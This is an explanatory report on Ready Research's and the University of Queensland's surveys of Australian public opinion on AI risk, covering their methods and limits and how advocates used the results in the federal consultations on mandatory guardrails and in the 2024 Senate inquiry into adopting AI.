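# Ready Research's surveys on AI risk in Australian policy consultations and debate

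## Ready Research and its surveys of Australians on AI risk

Ready Research is an Australian group of behavioural scientists. In early 2024, the group and the University of Queensland ran the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), in which 1,141 Australian adults answered questions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and what their government should do. Researchers at the university ran a second SARA, with 933 adults, in 2025.

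Australia was still working out how to govern AI when SARA's results came out. In January 2024 the federal government had published its interim response to a consultation on AI rules, and in September it proposed mandatory guardrails, ten legal duties for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. A Senate committee also took evidence on AI that year, and campaigners wanted an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Advocates used SARA's figures in all three debates. How well the figures support their arguments depends on how the researchers produced them.

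### The group, its funders and Good Ancestors

Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and Michael Noetel founded Ready Research in 2019 as a volunteer group. Its subjects came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Slattery set it up to pursue "critical but neglected research topics", according to a staff profile from BehaviourWorks Australia, the Monash University unit where he and Saeri both worked. The EA Forum's *Ready Research* page first described the group as volunteers, but a later edit said it offered research, training and communication services, which suggests paid work.

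Ready Research is hard to separate from the University of Queensland. It has an academic arm, which Noetel leads from the university, and a separate consulting team. Noetel is an associate professor of psychology there, and the university biography *Associate Professor Michael Noetel* lists safeguarding humanity's future through AI governance as a career goal. Several of the others have held two or three affiliations at once. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI risks, lists Slattery and Saeri under both Ready Research and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It lists Noetel under Ready Research and Queensland, and Jess Graham, who worked on SARA, under Queensland alone. The four were still working together in 2026, when UQ News (2026) announced their survey of 272 AI experts with Neil Thompson of MIT.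 The announcement gave only Queensland and MIT as their affiliations.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects in and around the effective altruism movement, paid for the 2024 survey. The university's ethics office reviewed it. The funding does not make the percentages wrong, but the team that chose the questions has a background in this movement, whose members have worried about extinction from AI for longer than most people. The team said openly that it aimed to give governments and companies evidence to act on.

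Good Ancestors, the Australian policy charity that has often cited SARA, has similar backing. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended two grants to it totalling $582,000 over two years, for advocacy on catastrophic risks. The charity's chief executive, Greg Sadler, spent 15 years in the Australian public service. Good Ancestors has told donors on Manifund, a fundraising site, that the government, mainstream think tanks and industry groups cite its work. On its page *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*, the charity says the institute it wanted would evaluate advanced systems, drive research on their safety and work with its counterparts abroad. The page links to SARA among its key resources.

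### How the 2024 survey worked

Respondents took the survey online between 18 January and 5 February 2024. They came from a panel of people willing to take surveys, run by a commercial firm called the Online Research Unit. The researchers set quotas for gender, age group and state or territory to get roughly the right mix of each. The project took three people about two weeks of full-time work.

A sample that meets its quotas for gender and state can still have too many graduates. To correct for this, the team used multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), a statistical method that models answers by demographic group and then weights the groups to match the census.

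The weighting adjusts the survey results to match the makeup of the population in the census. Suppose 70 of 100 respondents have degrees and 60% of them want a regulator, while 80% of the 30 without degrees do. The raw result is 66%. If only 30% of adults in the census have degrees, the corrected figure is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 80, or 74%. In general, if group *g* has *N* people in the census and the model's estimate of support in that group is *p*, the national estimate is the sum of *N* × *p* over all groups, divided by the total population.

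The regression improves estimates for groups with few respondents. SARA's model used sex, age, state or territory, and education. With, say, six age bands and four levels of education, that makes 384 combinations, or about three respondents in each. If three young Tasmanian men without degrees all oppose AI, that is too little evidence to estimate that 100% of similar men do. The model moves their figure towards the answers of similar people elsewhere, and moves it further when there are fewer respondents. It cannot correct for badly worded questions, or for differences between people who join survey panels and their neighbours that the census does not record, such as how much they read about technology.

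### What Australians answered in 2024

The most widely repeated result was that 8 in 10 respondents agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The wording follows a 2023 statement signed by many AI scientists and company heads. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024), written for a general audience, refers instead to preventing "catastrophic risks", which is a broader and milder proposition.

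Support for a national regulator was even higher, at 86%, which the team rounded to 9 in 10. The team had in mind a regulator modelled on the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which approves medicines in Australia. Two-thirds of respondents would have supported a six-month pause in AI development.

Respondents also picked three priorities for the government from a list. Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first. At least a quarter chose each of several others, including safety audits before release, making companies liable for harm, and reducing job losses. Of 14 possible bad outcomes, respondents worried most about AI acting in unsafe or untrustworthy ways or against human values, and least about surveillance and biased decisions. AI ranked third among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 3 respondents thought AI was at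 least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years.

More respondents supported developing AI (4 in 10) than opposed it (3 in 10). Four in 10 expected AI to do more good than harm, and the same share expected more harm than good.

Noetel and colleagues argued from this evidence that Australians wanted safety and regulation first, whereas the interim response relied on voluntary standards and labels. They called for a dedicated regulator, independent audits and an "AI safety lab" able to audit the most advanced systems.

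Reports differ on how many Australians want their country to lead international work on governing AI. The team reported 8 in 10 in one place and 9 in 10 in the 2024 article. Good Ancestors' *Australian AI Policy White Paper* gives 94% for Australian leadership on governance, alongside SARA's 86% for a regulator. No one's argument depends on the leadership figure, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the original survey before repeating any of these numbers.

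### The 2025 survey

The second wave asked more about trust and about choices between goods. In Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, the main results are these:

- 23% trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.
- 74% worry that the government will regulate AI too little, and 26% that it will regulate too much.
- 72% would have the government put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.
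- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

Noetel was arguing against the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, which had called AI-specific regulation a "last resort" because clumsy rules could slow adoption. The survey gave some grounds for disagreeing. When asked what stops people from using AI, 57% of respondents named privacy and 32% named distrust of the companies that make it. Nine in 10 said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would raise their trust. They might not use AI more as a result, though, since people are poor at predicting their own behaviour.

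Ready Research's part in this wave is doubtful. Neither Noetel's article nor the University of Queensland's notice *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), which cites a technical report of 26 November 2025, mentions the group. Noetel leads the group's academic arm, so this wave shares people and methods with earlier ones, but it is safer to call SARA 2025 a University of Queensland survey than a Ready Research one.

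### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

In the 2025 survey, 94% of respondents expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. In an article, Noetel compared that standard with forecasts of AI catastrophe and concluded that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times riskier using AI experts' figures. The article opens with a scenario in which five long-haul Boeing Dreamliners crash every day.

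The five airliners follow from the figure of 4,000. About 150 people a year die on commercial flights, and 4,000 times that is 600,000 a year, or about 1,640 a day, enough to fill five airliners with about 330 people each.

The figure of 600,000 deaths is an expected value, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, rather than a count of actual deaths. A 2% chance of an event that kills a billion people has an expected toll of 20 million, although the real toll will be either zero or a billion. Noetel starts from forecasts by people with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Daily plane crashes are a poor comparison because, on those same forecasts, by far the most likely outcome is that no such catastrophe happens this century.

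The article doesn't show how it gets from 2% to 4,000, but the implied death toll can be calculated. Over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, 600,000 deaths a year comes to about 44 million. A 2% chance of catastrophe gives that expected toll if the catastrophe would kill about 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity. The 4,000 figure depends heavily on that death toll. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of the world's 8.2 billion people, AI would be about 1,500 times as deadly as flying, and if it killed everyone, nearly 15,000 times.

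Noetel also presents the five daily crashes as the level of risk that Australians face, although the 600,000 is a worldwide figure and Australia's share by population would be about 2,000 a year. The evidence behind the two risks differs too. Airlines and regulators count actual deaths over billions of passenger trips, whereas the AI figure is a judgement about something that has never happened.

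Still, the gap is so wide that the broad point holds even if the forecasts are far off. For AI to match aviation on this measure, the 2% would have to fall to 0.0005%, or one chance in 200,000 by 2100. If the forecasters' estimate were a hundred times too high, AI would still be 40 times as deadly as flying. A reader who thinks nobody can forecast such things has no reason to accept any multiple, and it is hard to see how a survey could change that reader's mind.

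### Did the questions create the concern?

Soon after the 2024 results came out, a sympathetic reader raised a mild worry with the team that the survey had led people to express more concern than they felt. The reader thought the answers looked suspiciously like the views of specialists in extinction risk, and found it odd that people who wanted so much regulation, and even a pause, mostly supported developing AI.

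Noetel did not think the two were in conflict. People like technology and also want the government to protect them from the worst of it, much as Australians support both buying nuclear submarines and banning nuclear weapons. But Noetel conceded that the survey had not shown people the trade-offs, and did not know whether doing so would have changed their answers. The concession was fair, because it is easy to agree that preventing extinction should be a priority when the question doesn't mention what would have to be given up for it.

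The 2025 questions partly answer the objection because they asked about trade-offs. Eighty per cent of respondents accepted the ten-year delay, and a majority accepted even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human life. If respondents in 2024 had expressed concern only to be polite to the questioner, one would expect that concern to fall further when it meant accepting delays or giving up such benefits.

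Two doubts remain. The delay question includes the premise that the risk is 5% and that waiting would cut it to 0.5%, so someone who thinks there is no risk can still say yes. Noetel himself also remarked in a 2024 reply that most people are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%, a range that covers every probability in these trade-off questions. The answers probably show that people will accept a long wait for a much safer technology, but they are weak evidence of how much people would give up for each percentage point of risk reduction.

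### How other polls compare

Roy Morgan, a large Australian polling company, asked about extinction more bluntly. In October 2025, it polled 3,543 adults by text message, asking whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades. *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25% said yes and 75% said no. In 2023, 20% had said yes in a poll that Roy Morgan ran with the Campaign for AI Safety, an advocacy group.

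A second comparison comes from SafeAI, a campaign whose research Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, publishes. For *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), Talbot Mills Research polled 2,010 adults in January 2026. The pollsters first asked people to name the biggest risk of AI in their own words, and later showed them a list of 17 concerns. Set beside SARA, the answers vary enormously with the question:

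| Poll | What respondents judged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SARA 2024 | Preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority | 80% agree |
| *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* | Concern about AI becoming conscious and surpassing human control (from a list) | 68% very or moderately concerned |
| SARA 2024 | AI will cause human extinction within 50 years | About 1 in 3 say at least moderately likely |
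| Roy Morgan | AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years | 25% yes |
| *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* | The biggest risk of AI (in their own words) | 10% name loss of control or misaligned AI |

These results are compatible. A person may doubt that AI will kill everyone and still want governments to guard against it, as people do with house fires. But the last row is relevant to the complaint about leading questions. Unprompted, people mentioned jobs (22%), misinformation and privacy (15% each), and crime (11%) more often than loss of control. Even on SafeAI's list, AI escaping control ranked second from the bottom, whereas unsafe and misaligned AI ranked first in SARA. SARA is therefore good evidence that Australians take catastrophic risk seriously when someone raises it, but weak evidence that it is their biggest day-to-day worry.

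The polls' results on regulation are closer than they first appear. Given three options, 53% of SafeAI's respondents chose a balanced approach, with clear rules that still allow innovation, while 36% chose strict rules and 5% minimal rules. The pollsters then asked those in the middle which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Including their answers raised support for strict rules to 69% and for minimal rules to 22%. That 69% is close to the 72% and 74% in SARA 2025, where respondents also had to choose a side, so the two surveys probably measured the same public opinion. But the forced choices don't show that the balanced approach is the most popular position, or that nearly a third of the people who hold it lean towards minimal rules. Support for the balanced approach has fallen to 53% from 61% in August 2025.

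A survey of 1,511 Australians by the federal privacy regulator found that 4% trusted AI companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026), compared with 23% in SARA. The two surveys asked different questions, since trusting a company to keep AI safe is narrower than trusting it in general, and the regulator's respondents were thinking about privacy. In SafeAI's survey, which asked a third version of the question, 62% thought AI companies were more likely to be chasing profit at any cost than building in proper safeguards.

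Support for AI rules extends beyond Australia. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study across several countries, found that citizens generally put safety ahead of innovation and prefer public oversight to industry self-regulation. The researchers also criticised most earlier studies for measuring general attitudes to AI and saying little about which rules people would choose. Some of that criticism applies to SARA 2024, which showed that Australians wanted a regulator but revealed much less about what powers they thought it should have or what it should cost.

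By January 2026 the Australian government had announced a National AI Plan and an AI Safety Institute, but only 9% of SafeAI's respondents had heard of either. After the pollsters described them, most respondents thought they could work.

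## The industry department's consultations and the proposed mandatory guardrails

The industry department consulted twice on how to regulate AI, before and after SARA. The first consultation, Safe and Responsible AI, ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023. The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, and SARA's fieldwork began the next day. The researchers released their results in March, and the department proposed the mandatory guardrails in September. SARA could therefore have influenced the guardrails, but not the interim response or the earlier submissions.

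### The case for catastrophic risk before the survey

The 2023 consultation drew over 500 submissions, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and 345 people attended its virtual town halls. No submission from Ready Research is known for either this consultation or the one in 2024.

The charity Good Ancestors did make a submission. It explains in *Safe and Responsible AI* that it feared the government was overlooking existential and catastrophic risks in pursuit of economic benefit. It asked the government to acknowledge those risks and to prepare for new dangers such as "rogue AIs" and present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms. It also wanted funding for safety research, an Australian lab to assess and build safe AI models, and a legal system that would hold people accountable for the harm their AI caused.

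Noetel and colleagues also made those last three requests in their March 2024 article about SARA. The survey gave advocates evidence of public support for a programme they already had.

Gradient Institute made the same argument as Good Ancestors, complaining in its *Submission response to AI regulation discussion paper* (2023) that the department had not acknowledged the new risks to public safety from "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. The department had therefore heard the argument from at least two organisations before SARA began.

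The department lacked a good measure of how many Australians agreed. Individuals wrote over 20% of the submissions, but people who write to a government consultation are unusually interested in its subject. Campaigners also encourage them to write. Good Ancestors, for example, ran workshops around Australia and online to help members of the public with their submissions. A survey with demographic quotas is much better evidence of what the wider public thinks, even with the weaknesses of an online panel.

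### What the interim response promised

In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), the Australian Government agreed with critics that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm from AI before it happened. It also reported broad agreement that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough for systems capable of causing harm. Industry groups wanted the government to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, such as an AI Act.

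The government's immediate steps were to work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard and voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and to appoint a temporary group of experts. Meanwhile, it would consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI and specific obligations for frontier and general-purpose models. It wanted low-risk uses to continue "largely unimpeded".

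The Australian Government's promise of mandatory safeguards was imprecise. In one passage it undertook to consider "what" mandatory safeguards were appropriate, and in another "whether" any were.

### How the researchers used SARA against the response

In a policy briefing and the March article, the SARA team welcomed the government's plans to strengthen the law on privacy, online safety and misinformation, but objected that the Australians it surveyed were more worried about AI causing harm through misuse or accident, about cyber attacks and about job losses. The team wanted the government to consider a wider range of risks, and it used the survey to argue for four stronger measures.

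The team contrasted the voluntary standard with public support for compulsory safety audits before release, citing the finding that at least a quarter of respondents put audits among their top three priorities for the government. This figure probably understates support, since a person can want audits and still rank three other things higher, but it does not show how many people would choose compulsory audits over a voluntary standard.

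The team also wanted the law to hold AI companies liable for harm. The evidence for this was the same kind as for audits, with the same limits.

SARA's evidence on a national regulator was much stronger because the survey asked about one directly and 86% were in favour. The government had not committed to a regulator, or even to a new law.

Because respondents had given catastrophic risks the highest priority, the team concluded that the government must be able to understand and respond to new risks from frontier and general-purpose models. That conclusion also assumes that these models carry the greatest risk of catastrophe, which the team took from experts rather than from the survey.

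The article was less fair to the government than the briefing, in which the team acknowledged the plans for mandatory safeguards in high-risk settings. In the article, Noetel and colleagues left out those plans and called the government's approach "targeted and voluntary". The phrase reasonably described what the government was doing in March 2024, but it was misleading about what the government was considering and made the gap between the government and the public look wider than it was.

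### The ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), the proposals paper, went well beyond the interim response. Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish an accountability process that sets out who is responsible for compliance
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. protect their systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data
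4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell users when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content
7. give people a way to challenge the system's use or its results
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records so that outsiders can check compliance
10. assess and certify that they comply with the other guardrails.

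These duties would not apply to most AI. The department proposed to judge each use by how severe and widespread its potential harm would be, whether to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to particular groups, or to society as a whole. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would count as high-risk, while software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not.

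The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI models, whatever their intended use, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them. It also asked whether a narrower test would work better, such as a threshold of computing power or the advice of a scientific panel.

Two of the duties on general-purpose AI relate to catastrophic risk. Developers would have to carry out adversarial testing, deliberately trying to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model that might have such capabilities would also have to tell the Australian government. The department accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, for example as a weapon, but thought it unclear how likely humans were to lose control of it. Most leading models come from overseas, so the department wanted its rules to match those elsewhere, particularly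 the European Union's AI Act and a bill then before Canada's parliament.

### Three ways to make them law

The department set out three legal options and did not choose between them.

Under a *domain-specific approach*, the government would add the guardrails to existing laws one at a time, and existing regulators would enforce them. Businesses already know these laws, and the government could learn as it went. But many existing regulators have no power over a product before it goes on sale, and different regulators might apply the guardrails differently.

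Under a *framework approach*, a new law would define high-risk AI and the guardrails for the whole economy. The definitions would have no force until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. The approach would make the rules more consistent, but regulators would still have only the powers those other laws gave them, which often do not cover developers.

A new *AI Act* would impose the duties directly on both developers and deployers. An independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce it. The main danger is duplication. For instance, a maker of medical software could be subject to both the AI Act and the rules on medical devices unless parliament exempted it.

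Only the AI Act came close to the regulator that SARA's respondents wanted. On the team's other demands, the paper moved some way towards them whichever option the government chose:

| The SARA team's demand | Interim response, January 2024 | Proposals paper, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory audits before release | Voluntary standard now, mandatory testing under consideration | Mandatory assessment before release, possibly by the developer itself |
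| Company liability for harm | More work needed on responding to harm | Existing liability laws need strengthening, with details left for later |
| National AI regulator | No commitment | Only under an AI Act |
| Priority for catastrophic risks | Obligations for frontier models under consideration | Guardrails for all general-purpose models, with tests for dangerous capabilities |

Letting developers certify their own products would not meet Noetel and colleagues' request for independent audits of high-risk systems. The department thought it might have to vary the arrangements over time because there might be too few qualified outside assessors at first.

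### What the department cited

The department cited SARA once, in the second of the paper's 112 footnotes. The footnote supports a statement in the introduction that the community expects governments to safeguard the safety and security of AI systems. It names Saeri, Noetel and Graham and credits the survey to the University of Queensland, without mentioning Ready Research. The department quoted none of the survey's percentages and did not use the survey to justify any particular guardrail.

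The citation shows that officials knew of the survey within six months of its publication and thought it reputable enough to use. It is weak evidence that SARA changed the policy, because the department could have supported such a general sentence with almost any Australian poll on AI, and it based the guardrails largely on the European and Canadian legislation. When the government announced the proposals, it credited its own consultation. "Australians told us they wanted to see stronger regulation", it said in a news release that the science news site Scimex carried in its *Expert Reaction*.

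In his university biography, Noetel writes that Australia's proposal for mandatory guardrails cites a different work, the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue he helped build. The proposals paper does not mention the Repository in its text or footnotes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also left both the Repository and SARA out of its source list for the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, the companion to the guardrails. Noetel most likely confused the Repository with SARA, since the same people worked on both, although he may have had another document in mind.

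The distinction matters because the two projects provide different kinds of evidence. The Repository was meant to bring scattered research on AI risks into one place, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. If the department had cited the Repository, that would suggest officials had used the team's work to decide which dangers the guardrails should cover. The footnote citing SARA shows only that they used the survey as evidence of what the public expected.

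### Responses to the proposals

The month-long consultation closed on 4 October 2024. The department had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, written for the law firm MinterEllison by Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024). The final total was over 300, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses*. No submission is known to have used SARA, though with so many, one may have.

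The charity Good Ancestors supported the general direction of the proposed guardrails. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary of its submission, it welcomed the department's attention to catastrophic harm and loss of control. It thought that a duty to identify and manage foreseeable risks could make a real difference at leading AI labs. The summary does not mention SARA.

Its main objection was to applying a single set of guardrails to every model, system, developer and deployer, which it expected would regulate some too much, others too little, or both. A small firm that uses AI to write staff rosters could fall under the same ten guardrails as a company building the world's most capable model. Rules light enough for the small firm might do little to restrain the AI company. The department had said it would tailor the guardrails to the risk, so the dispute was partly about whether it could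 do that with one common list.

The charity also complained about the timetable. The consultation was less than half as long as the one in 2023, and Good Ancestors had no time to coordinate a response from Australians for AI Safety, the coalition behind a 2023 open letter to the industry minister, Ed Husic.

### What happened to the guardrails

By September 2025 the guardrails had lost much of their support in government. The Productivity Commission had called for a pause until the government completed a "gap analysis" of which AI risks existing regulators could handle. The governing Labor Party was divided. Tim Ayres, who had replaced Husic as industry minister, favoured a "lighter touch", while Husic still wanted a comprehensive framework, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*.

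Saeri, who co-wrote SARA, contributed to a report that month that addressed the Commission's question directly. Sixty-four experts assessed five national-scale threats from AI. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by two of the report's contributors, accepted that existing regulators had most AI risks under control, but found that general-purpose AI posed risks to national security and that current measures against them were inadequate. The expert report was better suited than SARA to answering the Commission, because SARA surveyed the public, who have no way of knowing which risks a regulator can handle.

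In October the department replaced its voluntary standard with simpler guidance built on six practices. The National AI Plan followed in December 2025, and Dogan Kosterit (2026) describes it as the end of a transition that began with the proposed guardrails. By early 2026 the government was relying on voluntary standards, better skills and targeted changes to existing law, according to BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI*. The government had also announced an AI Safety Institute. None of the three options for imposing the ten guardrails had become law.

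SARA 2025 found that large majorities supported putting safety first, just before the government published the plan. The government still dropped the mandatory guardrails and chose the approach that the survey team had criticised in 2024.

### The dispute with the Productivity Commission

The Commission argues that Australia's privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination laws already apply to companies that use AI. Where these laws deal with a harm adequately, a second set of rules would add costs without adding protection, and badly designed rules could slow innovation and reduce the productivity gains from AI. The Commission therefore argues that a government should first look for gaps in existing laws, fill them by amending those laws where it can, and write AI-specific law only as a last resort.

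In 2024, the industry department had already described some gaps in existing law. Many laws apply to the business that uses an AI system rather than the company that built it, and many take effect only after someone has suffered harm. Supporters of the guardrails saw these gaps as reason enough to act, while the Commission wanted a full analysis before the government committed. How much the delay matters depends on how soon one expects serious harm and whether the government could repair it afterwards.

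In January 2026, Noetel responded to the Commission's argument about AI adoption, saying that the real obstacle was a lack of trust rather than over-regulation. He attributed this lack of trust to the gap between the safety people expect and the safety they get. If he is right, stronger rules would increase adoption. He cited the worries about privacy and AI companies in SARA 2025, and added that 83% of respondents believed regulation already lagged behind the technology.

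The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had already written in its 2024 proposals paper that low public trust was slowing adoption, though it cited no evidence. The Australian Government had earlier listed low trust as a barrier alongside a lack of skills, poor IT infrastructure, cost and uncertainty about regulation. Uncertainty about regulation could support either side's argument, since a clear AI law might remove it and a long debate about one would prolong it.

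### Can the survey show that distrust holds back adoption?

Noetel's argument holds only if distrust keeps people from using AI, new rules reduce that distrust, and the resulting gain in use is larger than any loss the rules cause. SARA 2025 has some evidence for the first two conditions and none for the third.

The evidence for the first step is the reasons people give. Someone can name privacy as a concern and still use a chatbot every day, so the 57% of adults who named it have not necessarily avoided AI because of it. The evidence for the second step is respondents' own prediction that safeguards would increase their trust.

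The Commission and Noetel disagree about the third step, and a survey of the public is poorly suited to settling the disagreement. The cost of regulation falls first on companies, which may delay a product, raise its price or keep it out of Australia, and consumers would rarely know. Australia also had no AI-specific law of the kind in dispute when the survey took place, so respondents could hardly have said that over-regulation had stopped them.

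Whether Noetel or the Commission is right depends on the missing numbers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults use AI, and that a third of the other 40 don't because they distrust the companies. If new rules persuaded half of those 13 or so people to start, about 67 would use AI. But if the rules also led companies to withdraw products that a tenth of the 67 depended on, the number would fall back to about 60. If the loss were smaller, AI use would still rise overall and Noetel would be right, while a larger loss would reduce it, as the Commission expects.

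Better evidence would come from behaviour. Researchers could offer people the same AI tool with and without an independent safety certificate and compare how many used it. They could also compare how quickly businesses adopted AI in similar countries before and after one of them passed an AI law, although other differences between the countries would make the results hard to interpret.

Noetel could have made a case for regulation without the causal claim. A government could act on the preference for safety over innovation in SARA 2025 even if the Commission were right that regulation would reduce productivity somewhat. The question would then be how much productivity Australians would give up for how much safety. SARA measured how many years of delay they would accept, not how much lost income.

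## The Senate inquiry into adopting AI

On 26 March 2024 the Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, a temporary committee to examine the opportunities and effects of AI in Australia. The SARA team released its survey results the same month, and the Australian Senate (2024) called for written submissions by 10 May. Advocates therefore had about six weeks to present the results to senators, which they could not do during the department's 2023 consultation.

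Six senators sat on the committee. Two came from the governing Labor Party, including the chair, Tony Sheldon. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds came from the opposition Coalition of Liberals and Nationals, David Shoebridge came from the Greens, and David Pocock was an independent. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reproduces the terms of reference, which listed bias, discrimination, error, threats to democracy and environmental damage, but not catastrophic risk. The committee was still free to take evidence on catastrophic risk.

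The committee held hearings from May to September, published an interim report on AI and elections in October, and delivered its final report, with 13 recommendations, in November. The first three dealt with how to regulate AI in general. The others covered Australia's AI industry, workplaces, copyright, automated decisions and data centres.

### Four submissions from a small circle

Four of the submissions came from Ready Research, one of its founders, or campaigners who used SARA. The Australian Senate committee drew on all four in its chapter *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*.

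| Submission | Author | What the author wanted | What the committee used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Peter Slattery, co-founder of Ready Research | A body to oversee AI, with functions such as evaluating models | Evidence of support for such a body |
| 48 | Ready Research | A body to oversee AI, with functions such as evaluating models | Evidence of support for such a body |
| 96 | Australians for AI Safety | An AI Safety Institute | Evidence of support for such a body |
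| 105 | Good Ancestors | An AI Safety Institute, and safety screening of synthetic DNA | SARA's finding on audits, and Australia's international commitments on AI safety |

Good Ancestors made the most use of public opinion. It describes its submission as an account of what Australians think about AI safety, followed by the ways AI could become dangerous, including misuse and loss of control. Most of its advice concerned the institute. It also wanted Australia's biosecurity import rules changed to require suppliers of made-to-order DNA to screen it, because someone could use AI to help design a dangerous organism and then order the DNA for it.

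More than 40 Australian AI experts signed the submission from Australians for AI Safety. They argued that Australia had not yet positioned itself to learn from other countries' safety work or contribute to it. They wrote that people often learn about a technology's dangers only after an accident, and that Australia must not wait for one with systems that might match or surpass human abilities.

These submissions were not independent of one another. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors was also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety.

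### The hearing of 16 August

Sadler gave evidence in August beside Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Both wanted an AI Safety Institute. Pour warned that the next generation of models could gravely endanger the public, and said an institute could also help Australia build an export industry in AI safety. His company does the kind of work an institute would do or fund, so he also had a commercial interest in the proposal. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also told the committee that Australia would benefit from joining the growing network of institutes.

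*AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* (2024), a news release about the hearing from the coalition Australians for AI Safety, cited two polls to support the coalition's case. The first, from the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, found that more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The release later cited SARA, describing it as research from the University of Queensland. The order suited the argument, since SARA's respondents had split evenly on whether AI would do more good or more harm.

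The coalition also wrote that "most respondents" in SARA wanted the government to focus on preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. Respondents chose that option most often, but each person picked three, so this does not necessarily mean that a majority chose it.

At the hearing, after witnesses described what Canada and Britain spent on their institutes, Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me". Senators later asked for more information in writing, and the Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* lists five replies from Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence. Pocock asked how Australia should fund and organise an institute, and how it should regulate deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Shoebridge asked how the Canadian and European AI laws would work in Australia, and how to engage the government on safety issues that cut across departments. Sheldon asked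 about workplaces. Public opinion does not appear in any of the five titles.

### What the committee cited

The chapter on regulation mentions SARA once, at paragraph 2.149, in a discussion of how to audit AI systems. The Australian Senate reports strong public interest in audits there, and says mandatory audits before release were the priority respondents chose second most often. It describes SARA as a University of Queensland survey and cites page 5 of Good Ancestors' submission.

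The finding is accurate, but the committee left out most of the information needed to judge it. It did not give the share of respondents who chose audits or explain how they chose. It also omitted respondents' top priority, which mattered most to Good Ancestors and the SARA team.

The chapter does not mention SARA's finding that 86% of respondents supported a national regulator. That finding would have been more useful, since the committee was about to choose between the department's three legal options.

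The industry department had cited the researchers directly, but the committee got the finding second-hand, from a charity that wanted an institute. The chapter mentions Ready Research only in footnote 122, which lists it among submitters who wanted an oversight body with functions such as evaluating AI models and gives no survey results.

That footnote lists six submissions as examples. Three came from Slattery, Ready Research and the coalition, and a fourth came from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival. The other two came from Infosys, an Indian technology company, and an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Support for an oversight body therefore extended beyond people worried about extinction, but only two of the six examples show this.

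The committee also heard two proposals for how audits might work. Infosys wanted a new profession of algorithmic auditors, with standards and codes to assure users that a system was safe and legal. The Kingston AI Group, made up of Australian AI professors, preferred a central audit body that would hold companies to their own statements about their products. It thought such a body could adapt faster than fixed legal requirements. The committee recommended neither proposal, leaving audits to be covered by the guardrails.

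### Why the majority wanted an AI Act

The majority's first recommendation was a dedicated AI Act for high-risk uses, the strongest of the department's three options. The majority rejected the weakest option, adding guardrails to existing laws one at a time, because it would produce inconsistent rules, leave gaps between them, and require Parliament to keep updating many separate laws as the technology changed. The majority admitted that an Act might duplicate existing rules, but judged that the benefits of coordination and consistency with other countries outweighed this.

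The majority's second recommendation was to define "high-risk" uses through general principles and a non-exhaustive list of examples. A fixed list would soon miss some uses, while principles alone would leave companies unsure whether the law applied to them. The Law Council and the Tech Council, which represents technology companies, had both supported this compromise.

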